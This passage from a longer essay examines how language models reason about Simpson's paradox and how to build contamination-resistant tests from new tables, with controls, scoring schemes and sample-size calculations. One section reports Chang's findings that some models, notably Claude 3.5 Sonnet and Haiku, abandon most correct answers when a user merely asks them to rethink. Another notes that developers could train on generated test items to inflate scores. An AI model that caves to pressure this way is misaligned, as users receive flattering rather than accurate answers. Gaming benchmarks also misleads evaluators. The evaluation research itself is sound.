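Renaming experiments measure models against a perfect reasoner, but people also break the rules of causal inference. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, none of them a reasoning model, with 48 people from an earlier study.

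Every problem had two independent causes of one effect, a structure called a *collider*. In one version, high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. People and models rated from 0 to 100 how likely one of the three was, given information about the others. The researchers kept the names but varied the direction of the effects, so that high urbanization raised mobility in some versions and lowered it in others. Someone relying on beliefs about real cities would do worse in some versions than in others.

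The two causes are independent, so if nothing is known about the effect, learning that one cause is present should not change the rating of the other. People still rated the second cause as more likely when the first was present, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake to a greater degree. The other three models did not make this mistake.

Once we know that a lawn is wet, finding out that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. This is called *explaining away*. People did it only weakly. Gemini correctly lowered its rating of one cause when told that the other was present, but hardly raised it when told that the other was absent. Claude correctly raised its rating when the other cause was absent, but failed to lower it when the other cause was present.

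Dettki and colleagues then fitted a causal model to each set of ratings. The correlation between the ratings and the fitted values was 0.88 for GPT-4o and Gemini, 0.83 for Claude, 0.77 for people and 0.50 for GPT-3.5. For the three stronger models, allowing the two causes to have different strengths did not improve the fit enough to justify the extra complexity, so there was little sign that their ratings favoured whichever cause was more plausible in real life. A good fit shows that the ratings are consistent with some set of causal strengths, but not that they are correct, because the problems never said how strong the causes were. People answered with a slider that started at 50, which may have drawn their ratings towards the middle.

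## The kidney-stone and Berkeley tables as test questions

Testers can check whether a chatbot understands Simpson's paradox by giving it the kidney-stone table or the Berkeley admissions figures and comparing its reply with the textbook answer. But the textbook answers are easy to find, so they may be in the model's training data. The textbook answer for the Berkeley table is also right for only one of the questions people ask about it.

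### The Berkeley admissions data

For the autumn of 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women, which looked like discrimination against women. DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*, a course page based on a statistics textbook by Freedman, Pisani and Purves, gives the figures for six departments:

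| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 44.5% | 30.3% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

The bottom row follows from the rounded rates above it. The DePaul page lists 835 men for department A, but 825 fits the total of 4,526 applicants in the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, which draws on an earlier edition of the same textbook.

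The gap in the totals comes from which departments people applied to. About half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, while only 7% of the women did. Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments, and men in the other two (C and E). Although nearly everyone calls these data an example of Simpson's paradox, they don't meet the strict definition, which requires the comparison to reverse in every subgroup.

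Retellings are often less precise than the data. Scientific American's *How a statistical paradox can make research findings fall apart* says that more women than men were admitted in four of the six largest departments. That is true of admission rates but not of the number admitted, since department A admitted about 89 women and 512 men.

Peter Bickel, E. A. Hammel and J. W. O'Connell published the original Berkeley analysis in *Science* in 1975. Few departments admitted significantly more or fewer women than expected, and about as many of those seemed to favour women as men. After correcting for women's tendency to apply to departments that are harder to get into, they found a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women.

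The Pennsylvania page makes a similar correction for the six departments. It averages the admission rates for each sex, weighting each department by its share of all applicants, male and female. The adjusted rates are 39% for men and 43% for women. Nearly all of this difference comes from department A. Across the other five departments, the two adjusted rates are almost identical, at about 33%.

### Department as a mediator

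The calculation has the same form as the back-door adjustment for kidney stones, but it is used for a different kind of question. A stone's size is fixed before the surgeon chooses an operation, so size is a confounder. At Berkeley, an applicant's sex may influence the choice of department, through upbringing, schooling or career expectations, and the department then influences the chance of admission. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this makes department a mediator, which one should not normally adjust for.

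Adjusting is still reasonable here because the usual question is whether the departments discriminated. The encyclopedia gives the example of a Black job applicant whom earlier discrimination kept from gaining qualifications. Her race may have kept her from getting the job through its effect on her qualifications, but whether this employer discriminated depends on whether she would have been more likely to get the job if she had been white and had the same qualifications. The part of an effect that remains when the mediator keeps the value it would have had without the change in the cause is called the *natural direct effect*.

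For Berkeley, the corresponding question is how many of the women would have been admitted if the departments had treated them as men, with every woman applying where she did. One takes the men's admission rates and weights them by where the women applied:

Σ P(admitted | man, department) × P(department | woman) = 30.3%

The women's actual rate was also 30.3%, so on this calculation the direct effect is zero. The reverse calculation, which applies women's admission rates to men's choice of departments, gives 51.5%, 7 points above the men's actual rate. The 4-point advantage on the Pennsylvania page lies between the two because it weights departments by everyone's applications. The results differ mainly because department A, where women did much better, received 31% of the men's applications and only 6% of the women's. None of the three shows a disadvantage for women, but a statement such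 as "the departments favoured women by 4 points" depends on the choice of weights.

All three also assume that nothing else influences both the choice of department and the decision to admit. Suppose that only unusually well-prepared women applied to department A, while men applied there whatever their preparation. Women could then have been treated unfairly despite their 82% admission rate, because fair decisions would have given them an even higher one. Interpreting the kidney-stone table requires a similar assumption about surgeons, but there the adjustment is at least meant to estimate the whole effect of the operation.

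If someone asks about the total effect of sex on admission, meaning whether being a woman lowered an applicant's chance of getting into one of these six departments by any route, the answer is yes, because 30.3% of women were admitted compared with 44.5% of men. A model that replied "no, this is Simpson's paradox" would be giving the textbook answer to a different question. A model that carefully distinguished the total effect from the direct effect might lose marks under an answer key that only accepts "no bias against women".

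### Four ways to pass

A model could answer the kidney-stone question correctly, without doing any arithmetic, by recalling that treatment A is better. Details in the reply sometimes reveal such recall. If a user pastes in an admissions table without naming the university, and the reply mentions Berkeley or a court case (Scientific American's version includes one), the model must have taken those details from memory.

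Another way is to recognize the table as an example of Simpson's paradox. Tables with two treatments, two subgroups and a row of totals often appear with that name and a standard explanation about lurking variables. Recognizing the paradox is useful. In a survey of university students described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only 12% correctly answered that a comparison can hold in both subgroups without holding in the total. But recognizing the paradox doesn't show which treatment is better, so the model has to get that from somewhere else.

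A model could also apply the rule "always trust the subgroups". It would still have to read the table and compare the rates, so it could handle numbers it has never seen, but it would have no reason for preferring the subgroups. Popular accounts don't always give one. Scientific American's account ends with a drug that does better than a placebo overall but worse among both men and women, and says there is no universal answer about whether to approve it. That example usually does have an answer. A drug doesn't change anyone's sex, so if sex is the only confounder, the subgroup comparison is correct.

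Finally, a model could work out the causal structure. It would infer that stone size is a confounder, because surgeons chose the operation partly by size, and compare the size-adjusted rates of 83.3% and 77.9%.

On the original kidney-stone table, recall, the "Simpson's paradox" label, the subgroup rule and a structural analysis all lead to treatment A, so the answer doesn't show which one the model used. Asking the model to explain itself is of limited help, since the explanation, the causal graph and the adjusted rates are also in print. The Berkeley table has the same problem. All four approaches suggest that there was no bias against women, provided the structural analysis is of the departments' decisions.

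### Changing the tables

Changing the question can separate the four approaches. The simplest change is to swap the rows, so that A has 289 successes in 350 patients and B has 273. B is then the better treatment for both small and large stones. A model that recalls "treatment A" will be wrong, while the subgroup rule and the structural analysis both give B. A model that recognizes the label would still diagnose the problem correctly, but whether it picked the right treatment would depend on how it completed the answer.

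The tester could instead keep the table's rows but change the numbers to remove the reversal. Suppose B had treated the same mix of stones as A, with 75 successes among 87 small stones and 181 among 263 large ones. B's success rates by size would be about the same as before, but its overall rate would fall to 73%, below A's 78%. A would then have the higher rate for both sizes and overall, so a model that still reported a paradox would be reacting to the table's layout.

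A disguised version of the question keeps the table's structure but changes its subject. The operations could become two methods of repairing boats, the stones could become small and large leaks, and a foreman could assign the large leaks to one of the methods. Recall then fails unless the numbers are enough to identify the original, which they may be if the counts are still 81/87 and 192/263. The other approaches should still work, provided that the new story explains how the foreman chose.

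Changing the causal structure is the only way to tell whether a model is analyzing the problem or just applying the rule of trusting the subgroups. Suppose the third variable is blood pressure after treatment, and a coin toss decides who gets which drug. With the same counts, B is now the better choice. A model that applies the subgroup rule would still choose A, as would one that recalls the original answer. A model that recognizes the table as Simpson's paradox would probably choose A too, because the standard explanation of the paradox warns against trusting the totals.

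| How the model answers | Rows exchanged | Reversal removed | Story disguised | Third variable becomes a mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the verdict | Wrong | Right by luck | No help, unless the numbers prompt recall | Wrong |
| Recognizes the label | Right diagnosis, uncertain choice | Reports a paradox that is not there | Right diagnosis, uncertain choice | Probably wrong |
| Trusts the subgroups | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
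| Identifies the structure | Right | Right | Right | Right |

In the original Berkeley example, department is a mediator, so the equivalent change is to make it a confounder. The women's column could stand for applicants who paid for an essay coach and the men's for those who did not. If applicants chose a department before deciding whether to hire a coach, department could influence both coaching and admission, which would make it a confounder. If it is the only one, the adjusted rates of 43% and 39% give the whole effect of coaching, and the raw rates of 30% and 45% are misleading.

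These predictions assume that a model uses only one approach, but a real model may combine several. It might recognize the label and then check the structure, as a statistician would. A model could also answer the mediator version from memory. The blood-pressure example is a standard one, sometimes printed beside the kidney-stone example, so a model could have stored both answers and the cue for each.

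The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces a less familiar example, the 1992 and 2002 verbal scores on the SAT, an American college admission test. The overall average rose over the decade, but the average in every grade group, from A+ down to C, fell by 7 to 12 points. One explanation is grade inflation. When schools mark more generously, the best B students become A− students, which lowers the average of the B group and may also lower that of the A− group. The 2002 groups therefore contain different kinds of students from the 1992 groups, and anyone who trusted the subgroups would wrongly conclude that students had become worse. These figures are also published, but they are a harder test of the subgroup rule than either of the famous tables.

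### Dutch research grants

A real table that resembles Berkeley's but has no reversal would be a natural test for over-recognition, the tendency to see the paradox wherever the layout suggests it. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) used such a table in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*. It gives the success rates of men and women applying for research grants in the Netherlands, by discipline.

The data come from a 2015 study by Romy van der Lee and Naomi Ellemers of 2,823 grant applications from young researchers. Physics Today's *Controversial Dutch study shows women continue to face gender bias in academia* (2015) reports that 17.7% of the men and 14.9% of the women succeeded. The P value was 0.045, so a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time if men and women had the same chance of success.

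Du and colleagues asked language models whether the data reveal a bias in favour of men. They report that all the models answered incorrectly, "either attributing the differences in raw percentages directly to gender or considering Simpson's paradox". Their own analysis supports neither reading. They say that women did not apply disproportionately to the more competitive disciplines, so the explanation for the Berkeley data does not apply here. They also calculated the difference between men's and women's odds of success in each discipline, divided it by its standard error, and found that the results looked like random variation. The gap in medical sciences was significant on its own, but when several disciplines are tested, one such result could easily occur by chance.

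This is weak evidence of over-recognition. Du and colleagues do not name the models in this test or say how many gave each answer, and a model that blamed the raw gap on gender had not considered Simpson's paradox at all. Considering the paradox is also not a mistake in itself, since checking for it is the obvious first step with a table like this. The accompanying benchmark covers ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model o4-mini, all now old.

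Both of the "incorrect" answers had been in print for years. Van der Lee and Ellemers had described their results as compelling evidence of gender bias. Albers (2015) put the opposing interpretation in the title of a reply in the same journal, *Dutch research funding, gender bias, and Simpson's paradox*. According to van der Lee and Ellemers's response, *Reply to Albers*, he argued that their conclusion rested on a statistical procedure that Simpson's paradox made inappropriate. *Reply to Volker and Steenbeek* (van der Lee and Ellemers, 2015) summarizes a second letter, by Volker and Steenbeek, as saying that the overall effect was only borderline significant and was prone to the paradox.

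So a model that reported either gender bias or Simpson's paradox may have been repeating one side of a published argument. Models could also have recalled the third answer, which Du and colleagues consider correct, because their analysis follows a 2019 textbook by Rafael Irizarry. A further test could present the same numbers as loan applications from two kinds of business to find out whether the layout or the published debate led models to the paradox. If they still reported a paradox, the layout would be the more likely cause.

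The answer key is also open to dispute. Van der Lee and Ellemers concede in *Reply to Albers* that correcting for discipline reduces the effect of gender. This would be surprising if, as Du and colleagues imply, the disciplines women applied to made no difference. The two accounts are compatible if the mix of disciplines explains part of the gap but does not reverse it. A grader would then need to accept "part of the gap reflects where women applied" but reject "this is Simpson's paradox", which is wrong by the strict definition.

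The lack of significant gaps within disciplines does not show that there was no bias, either. A gap that barely reaches significance among 2,823 applications will seldom do so in any one discipline, where the numbers are much smaller. (The women's success rate itself varies between accounts. Albers gives it as 14.4%, but only 14.9% is consistent with the P value of 0.045 that he quotes.)

### An admissions question under pressure

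*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) includes a disguised version of the Berkeley table. Between 2025 and January 2026, Chang tested models on 454 short scenarios, about 12% of which involve Simpson's paradox. In the one about admissions, department A admits a smaller share of its applicants than department B. But A admits a larger share than B among science and engineering applicants, and also among humanities applicants. The question is whether department A is less fair.

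The intended answer is no, because the departments attract different mixes of applicants and should be compared within each group of applicants. Unlike in the Berkeley case, the departments are being compared here, and the applicants' background is the third variable. Since people have their background before they apply, it is reasonable to treat it as a confounder. Remembering only that women applied to harder departments at Berkeley would not give a model the answer.

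A model can still answer by recalling the label and the subgroup rule, though. The scenario describes the reversal in words and gives no figures, so there is nothing to calculate, and "trust the subgroups" gives the intended answer. The Simpson's-paradox questions in Du and colleagues' benchmark have the same weakness, because their third variable is always a confounder.

Chang reports scores for each of Pearl's three levels but gives no separate score for this scenario. Simpson's paradox belongs mainly to the intervention level, where models judged 304 pieces of causal reasoning as valid or flawed. After each answer, right or wrong, the user said it might not be accurate and asked the model to rethink, and the model answered again.

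| Model | Correct at first | Correct answers abandoned | Correct after the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0% | 37.9% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 75.2% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 12.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 75.8% | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 20.7% | 87.2% |

Chang also had the user argue for the flawed conclusion and claim that colleagues agreed, which had almost no effect on most of the models. Simply asking the models to rethink did much more harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned three quarters of its correct answers. It also corrected all its mistakes, but there were only two possible answers, so any model that switches its answer whenever someone challenges it would do the same.

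These reversals don't establish that the first answers were recalled. A model that had worked out its answer could check its reasoning and stand by it, but it might also give up that answer as easily as a remembered one, because developers train chatbots partly on human approval, which can make them too ready to agree with the user. GPT-5.2 was much steadier than Claude 3.5 Sonnet despite a lower initial score, so accuracy and steadiness are at least partly separate.

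Chang also describes cases in which a model's written reasoning correctly identified a confounder but its final answer contradicted that reasoning. This makes it hard to tell the four ways of passing apart by reading explanations. A model can describe the right causal structure without using it, and can also reach the right answer without using it.

### An unmeasured risk

Researchers could measure directly how much memory helps by testing the same models on the famous tables and on new ones matched in difficulty, layout and causal structure. No published study appears to do this for the kidney-stone or Berkeley figures. There is good reason to suspect contamination, but without such a study nobody knows how large its effect is.

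Language models may have memorized the answers to both tables, since these usually appear in print directly underneath. GPT-4 had memorized parts of some standard causal graphs that are probably less widely known than the Berkeley case. But models don't always recall well-known examples. GPT-3 and GPT-4 both made errors in the kidney-stone graph when Zečević and colleagues asked about its variables, although the question did not include the table, which might have helped the models recall the example.

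Results from other tests can't show how much a memorized verdict helps a model on these tables. Tighidet and colleagues measured a drop when invented facts replaced real ones, but probably few of their encyclopedia articles came with a printed solution to the exact question asked. A memorized verdict could help a weak model by much more than that drop, and a strong model hardly at all. GPT-5.5, for instance, did well on new CLadder questions about choosing between overall and subgroup figures, so it would probably answer the kidney-stone question correctly even if it had never seen the table, and a correct answer wouldn't show whether it had.

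## How to build a test from new tables

A researcher can test how a model handles Simpson's paradox without help from memory by making new tables. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) describes a similar "guessing game" for people. A challenger picks a story and sets the numbers so that the data show the paradox, then tells an analyst the story but not the settings. The analyst draws a causal graph and guesses whether the totals or the subgroups give the right answer. The challenger then checks the guess by simulating a randomized trial on the same made-up population. A language model can take the analyst's place in this game.

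### The procedure

1. Choose a causal structure, which settles in advance whether the totals or the adjusted rates answer the question.
2. Draw a success rate for each treatment in each subgroup, and the number of cases behind each rate.
3. Keep the table only if the comparison reverses.
4. Write a new story that fits the structure and explains how the data arose.
5. Compute the answer, by back-door adjustment if the third variable is a confounder and from the totals if it is a mediator.

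If a test has only confounders and mediators, a model can pass by adjusting for whatever came before the treatment. Pearl gives a structure in which that rule fails. For example, the distance from a patient's home to the hospital might affect both which unit treats her and whether a nurse has visited her at home, while her frailty affects both the home visit and her recovery. The visit comes before the treatment, but it is a collider, so adjusting for it would create a link between distance and frailty. The unadjusted totals give the correct answer here, so a few such items would catch a model that decides what to adjust for by timing alone.

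Drawing the numbers completely at random is wasteful. *Association and Simpson conversion in 2×2×2 contingency tables* (2018) cites a proof that a random table of this size has a 1 in 60 chance of reversing, so finding 155 reversals would take about 9,300 draws. A computer can do that in moments, but some of the reversals will have differences too small to make a clear question. The method in *Odds are the sign is right* (2023) for turning random probabilities into whole numbers also leaves at least one cell with only one or two cases.

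Starting from the desired result is easier. The algorithm in *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) fixes the subgroup rates, then solves for group sizes that produce a reversal. Dai and Wang start from the overall rates instead, and give a formula that splits any two unequal rates into subgroups that reverse their order. From overall rates of 80% and 60%, it produces one subgroup with rates of 20% and 35% and another with 89% and 94%. A tester could use this formula to keep the overall rates of a famous table and replace all the subgroup figures.

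### The condition for a reversal

Suppose two hospital units, P and Q, treat both low-risk and high-risk patients. Let p₁ and p₂ be P's recovery rates for low-risk and high-risk patients, and q₁ and q₂ the same rates for Q. Let a be the low-risk share of P's patients and b the low-risk share of Q's. P is better in both groups but worse overall when

p₁ > q₁ and p₂ > q₂, but a·p₁ + (1 − a)·p₂ < b·q₁ + (1 − b)·q₂.

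*Simpson's Paradox and Collapsibility* (2014) traces this way of writing the paradox to a 1972 paper by Blyth.

The two requirements for a reversal in the kidney-stone table become a ≠ b and, if low-risk patients do better in both units, q₁ > p₂. According to a result in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if a set of rates allows a reversal, some choice of group sizes will produce one. A tester can therefore choose plausible rates first and then adjust the sizes.

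When both units treat the same number of patients, a little algebra shows how large the difference in mix has to be:

Q's total − P's total = (b − a)·G − D

D is P's lead after adjustment. G is the gap between the low-risk and high-risk recovery rates, averaged over the two units. The table reverses when (b − a)·G is greater than D.

### A worked example

A nurse grades 2,000 patients as low-risk or high-risk when they arrive. A lottery then sends a fifth of the low-risk patients and four fifths of the high-risk patients to unit P, which has more equipment. The rest go to unit Q. The table shows how many recovered.

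| | Low-risk | High-risk | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit P | 190/200 (95%) | 480/800 (60%) | 670/1,000 (67%) |
| Unit Q | 720/800 (90%) | 100/200 (50%) | 820/1,000 (82%) |

Which unit would have the higher recovery rate if it treated all 2,000 patients? Risk affected both where patients went and whether they recovered, so it is a confounder. There are 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 high-risk patients in all, so each group gets a weight of one half:

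P: 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 77.5%

Q: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.50 × 0.5 = 70%

P is the better unit, although Q leads by 15 points in the totals. In the formula above, b − a is 0.6 and G is 37.5 points, so the difference in mix gives Q a 22.5-point advantage. Subtracting P's adjusted lead of 7.5 points leaves Q's lead of 15.

The lottery guarantees that nothing except risk influenced both the choice of unit and recovery, so there are no hidden confounders to account for. It also helps detect models that rely on the textbook rule that random assignment makes the totals trustworthy. The totals are still misleading here because the odds differed between risk groups, so a model that applies the rule in response to the word "lottery" will wrongly choose Q.

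A small change to the table makes the arithmetic necessary. If Q had cured 776 of its 800 low-risk patients (97%), each unit would have the higher cure rate in one risk group, and "trust the subgroups" would give no answer. P would still be better after adjustment, at 77.5% to Q's 73.5%, but Q's lead in the totals would grow to about 21 points. *Odds are the sign is right* counts this as a reversal of the adjusted difference, a broader category than the strict paradox.

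The example's setting is a weakness in a test item, because hospitals that take sicker patients are a standard illustration of the paradox. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) used invented names such as "Glimber medicine" and "Drizzlemorn disorder" in some of its scenarios. Such names prevent a model from using what it has read about a real drug, but a medicine, a disorder and a list of patients still look like a textbook trial. A story about two kilns that fire thin and thick tiles would be less familiar. The tester should also give some of the stories to people to check that they are clear, since an unclear story can lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to memory.

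### Controls

A model that always trusts the subgroups would answer the example correctly. To catch such a model, the tester can keep all eight counts and turn the third variable into a mediator, as in the blood-pressure version of the kidney-stone table. Each patient is now assigned to a unit by a fair coin flip, and the columns separate patients who had no complication after treatment from those who did. In unit P, 800 of 1,000 patients had a complication, compared with 200 of 1,000 in unit Q. The totals now give the correct comparison, so Q is better, by 82% to 67%, and a model that adjusts for complications will recommend the worse unit.

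Another control removes the paradox, to catch a model that reports one because of the layout. Each unit keeps its recovery rates but treats 500 patients from each risk group:

| | Low-risk | High-risk | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit P | 475/500 (95%) | 300/500 (60%) | 775/1,000 (77.5%) |
| Unit Q | 450/500 (90%) | 250/500 (50%) | 700/1,000 (70%) |

P now leads in both groups and overall, and the raw totals equal the adjusted rates. The question should be about recovery rates, not odds, because odds ratios can behave strangely even when the mix is equal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. In this table, the odds of recovery in P are 2.1 times as high for low-risk patients and 1.5 times as high for high-risk patients, but only 1.48 times as high overall, so a model would be right to report that the overall ratio is lower than the ratio in either group.

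The last control is the kidney-stone table with its labels swapped, which detects a model that has memorized "treatment A" as the answer. Treatment B now has the open-surgery results and is better, with an adjusted success rate of 83.3% against 77.9% for A. This control only works if the prompt leaves out the names of the operations, because a model that has memorized "open surgery is better" will still be right if the prompt identifies B as open surgery. To test for that memory, the tester has to give open surgery the keyhole results and state in the prompt that the figures are fictional.

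### Crossing stories and numbers

The swapped table shows whether a model remembers the verdict, but not what triggers the memory. To find the trigger, a tester can pair both the famous story and a new one with each of two sets of numbers, the famous ones and altered ones. The table below assumes that stone size, or its equivalent in the new story, is always a confounder. A is better with the famous numbers and B with the altered ones. "Unreliable" means the model does about as well as guessing.

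| Famous story, famous numbers | Famous story, altered numbers | New story, famous numbers | New story, altered numbers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Unreliable | Unreliable | The story triggers a remembered verdict |
| Right | Unreliable | Right | Unreliable | The numbers trigger a remembered verdict |
| Right | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable | Recall needs both the story and the numbers |
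| Right | Wrong | Right | Right | The model can work out the answer, but the famous story overrides it |
| Right | Right | Unreliable | Unreliable | The model relies on knowing how surgeons choose, or the new story is unclear |
| Right | Right | Right | Right | The model does not need to remember the table |

A model that gets all four combinations right may be analyzing the causal structure or just following the subgroup results. The complication control can distinguish between these. If a model succeeds only with the famous story, it may have recalled a fact about surgeons and reasoned correctly from it. Stating the assignment rule in every version would remove that advantage.

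Real results will be percentages and will seldom be this tidy. Suppose a model scores 95% on the original combination, 80% on the famous story with altered numbers, 82% on the new story with famous numbers, and 78% when both are new. Altering the numbers lowers the score by 15 points in the famous story but only 4 in the new one. The new numbers may be slightly harder to work with, but that should affect both stories about equally, so the 11-point difference between the two drops is an estimate of what memory contributes.

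The estimate mixes two effects, because memory helps with the original table and hurts when the altered numbers favour B. To separate them, the tester can add altered tables in which A is still better. If a model does well on those and badly on the ones where B is better, it is probably repeating the verdict. The tester should also present each table with its rows in both orders, in case the model tends to pick whichever treatment comes first.

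### Scoring

A single mark for the final answer would hide most of what the controls reveal. The tester should mark the verdict, the reason and the arithmetic separately:

| | Risk recorded on arrival | Complication after treatment | Columns unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | P | Q | Cannot be determined |
| Reason | Risk affected where patients went | Treatment affects complications, and assignment was random | The answer depends on how the data arose |
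| Arithmetic | 77.5% and 70% | 67% and 82% | Either pair, if the model says what it assumes |

A model that answers "P, by 77.5% to 70%" in the complication version has chosen the wrong calculation but carried it out correctly. It should lose the marks for the verdict and the reason but get the marks for arithmetic. The arithmetic marking should also allow for rounding, perhaps by half a percentage point.

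Scoring rules can favor one causal structure. Du and colleagues score models on whether they recognize Simpson's paradox and correct for it. This suits their data sets, but it would reward the wrong answer in the complication version.

In the last column of the table, the story omits how patients reached the units and when the third variable arose. The same counts support P under one structure and Q under the other, so "cannot be determined" is correct. A model that explains which answer would follow from each structure should get full marks. The test also needs versions that explain the structure, because otherwise a model could score well by refusing to answer. Those versions should also rule out any other influence on both the treatment and the outcome, because otherwise a model could correctly object that a hidden confounder might exist.

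*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) used a similar check, pairing flawed problems with matching valid ones. In the part of the experiment that its researchers ran twice, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 never rejected a valid problem. But in one family of 20 flawed problems, neither model rejected more than two in either run. The problems were not about causes, but the results show why a test needs items that a model should decline, since both models would have looked flawless on the valid problems alone.

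The tester can also give credit only when a model gets both the risk version and the complication version of a table right. A model that always trusts the totals, or always trusts the subgroups, gets half the verdicts right but never gets both versions of a table right. Random guessing between P and Q would earn credit on a quarter of the tables. The marks for reasons are less dependable than these joint scores because a model's written reasoning can contradict its final answer, as Chang found.

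### How many tables

Asking a model about the kidney-stone table 1,000 times gives a precise estimate of how often it gets that table right, but the test still covers only one table. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that repeated answers to the same question are not independent, and that treating them as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. The same is true of questions that share material. In a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one that assumed independence. Rewording the prompt does not solve the problem, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats all the paraphrases of a question as one unit when it estimates uncertainty.

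A better test compares the famous kidney-stone table with many matched twins, which are new tables with the same structure, layout and size of differences. Suppose the tester makes 99 twins, asks about each of the 100 tables 20 times, and ranks the tables by number of correct answers. If fame made no difference, the kidney-stone table would be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so it would have a 5% chance of being in the top five. The comparison is useless if the model gets nearly every twin right, because memory could then hardly improve its accuracy.

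Asking each question several times still helps, up to a point. In an example of Miller's where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each one twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test. But single answers can vary a lot between runs. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed problems in another family on the first run and 8 on the second, but it gave the same verdict both times on only 11.

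The crossed design and the controls compare two versions of the same item, such as one set of new numbers told with the kidney-stone story and with the kiln story. The usual method for such pairs is McNemar's test, which looks only at the pairs where the model gets one version right and the other wrong. If d is the share of such pairs and g is the difference between the two scores, the number of pairs needed is

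n = (1.96·√d + 0.84·√(d − g²))² / g²

Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare Paired Proportions*, an online calculator, gives this formula and credits it to a 1987 paper by Connor. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size g. Suppose the two versions disagree in 20% of pairs and the tester wants to detect a gap of 10 points:

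n = (1.96 × √0.20 + 0.84 × √0.19)² / 0.10²

n = (0.877 + 0.366)² / 0.01 ≈ 155

The test would therefore need about 155 pairs. Miller's simpler formula gives about 150. In a typical run with 155 pairs, the model would get only the easier version right in about 23 and only the harder version right in about 8.

The tester would need more pairs if the versions disagreed more often or the gap were smaller. Disagreement in 40% of pairs would raise the number to about 310, and detecting a 5-point gap with 20% disagreement would take about 625. Close matching helps because it reduces disagreement unrelated to the change being tested. In an example from the Stata manual page *power pairedproportions*, a test with 100 pairs detects a 10-point gap 35% of the time when the correlation between the paired answers is 0.2, and 87% of the time when it is 0.8.

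McNemar's test comes in several versions, and the choice can decide whether a close result is significant. If 31 pairs disagree and split 21 to 10, the standard version gives a P value of 0.048 and the exact version gives 0.071. According to *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, the exact version needs noticeably more pairs than the standard one to reach the same power, while a compromise called the mid-p test needs at most about three more. Testers should choose a version before they see any results.

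The calculation assumes 155 independent pairs. If a tester uses the same five stories for all 155 sets of numbers, answers within each story will tend to be correlated, and the test will be less informative than one with 155 independent pairs. Writing a separate story for each pair avoids this. Otherwise the analysis has to treat each story as a cluster, which software such as *evalci* (2026) can do. The software can also correct for the number of comparisons, which matters when someone tests ten models and reports the one with a significant gap.

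### The limits of novelty

With new numbers and a new story, a model can't recall the answer to a particular table, but it can still recall the template. The complication control detects a model that has learned only to trust the subgroups, but a model could pass it by memorizing a longer rule that also covers mediators. As the tests include more causal structures, it becomes harder to distinguish a model that relies on such rules from one that understands the method, and at some point the distinction may stop mattering.

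Searching the web for a table's numbers is also not enough to show that the problem is new. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, point out that blog posts and teaching materials can preserve the structure of a test problem while changing its wording. They took 100 questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, and had GPT-4o rewrite them to describe the key subjects instead of naming them. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 points across six models and by 14.6 points for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B, while GPT-4o's own accuracy hardly changed. Reddy M and Karmakar interpret the drop as evidence that models rely on familiar wording, but the rewritten questions may just be harder, since the model also has to work out what each description refers to.

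Once someone publishes a test, its questions and answers can enter the training data of later models. This also applies to the two-unit table. Keeping the questions private helps for a while, but anyone who tests a commercial model has to send them to the company, which may keep them. Answers can also leak through papers that print examples.

Generating new tables for every test protects against recall of individual items, but not against training on the generator's output. Clarke and colleagues needed only 2,000 generated examples to teach small models to do well on CLadder, and a developer with access to a table generator could produce millions. Testers can slow this down by holding back entire causal structures as well as numbers and stories. A model trained only on confounders and mediators would then encounter a collider for the first time in the test, at least until examples of that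 structure were published.

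## What models do with constructed data

CausalPitfalls, the benchmark that accompanies the Dutch grants example, is the published work most similar to the tests described above. Du and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They simulated the data, so no model could have memorized the tables.

The benchmark has 15 challenges, each built around a common mistake in causal analysis. Each challenge has five data sets of more than 500 rows each and five versions of its question, for a total of 75 data sets and 75 questions. Du and colleagues tested ten models, of which only OpenAI's o4-mini (2025) is a reasoning model.

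### Simpson's-paradox data sets

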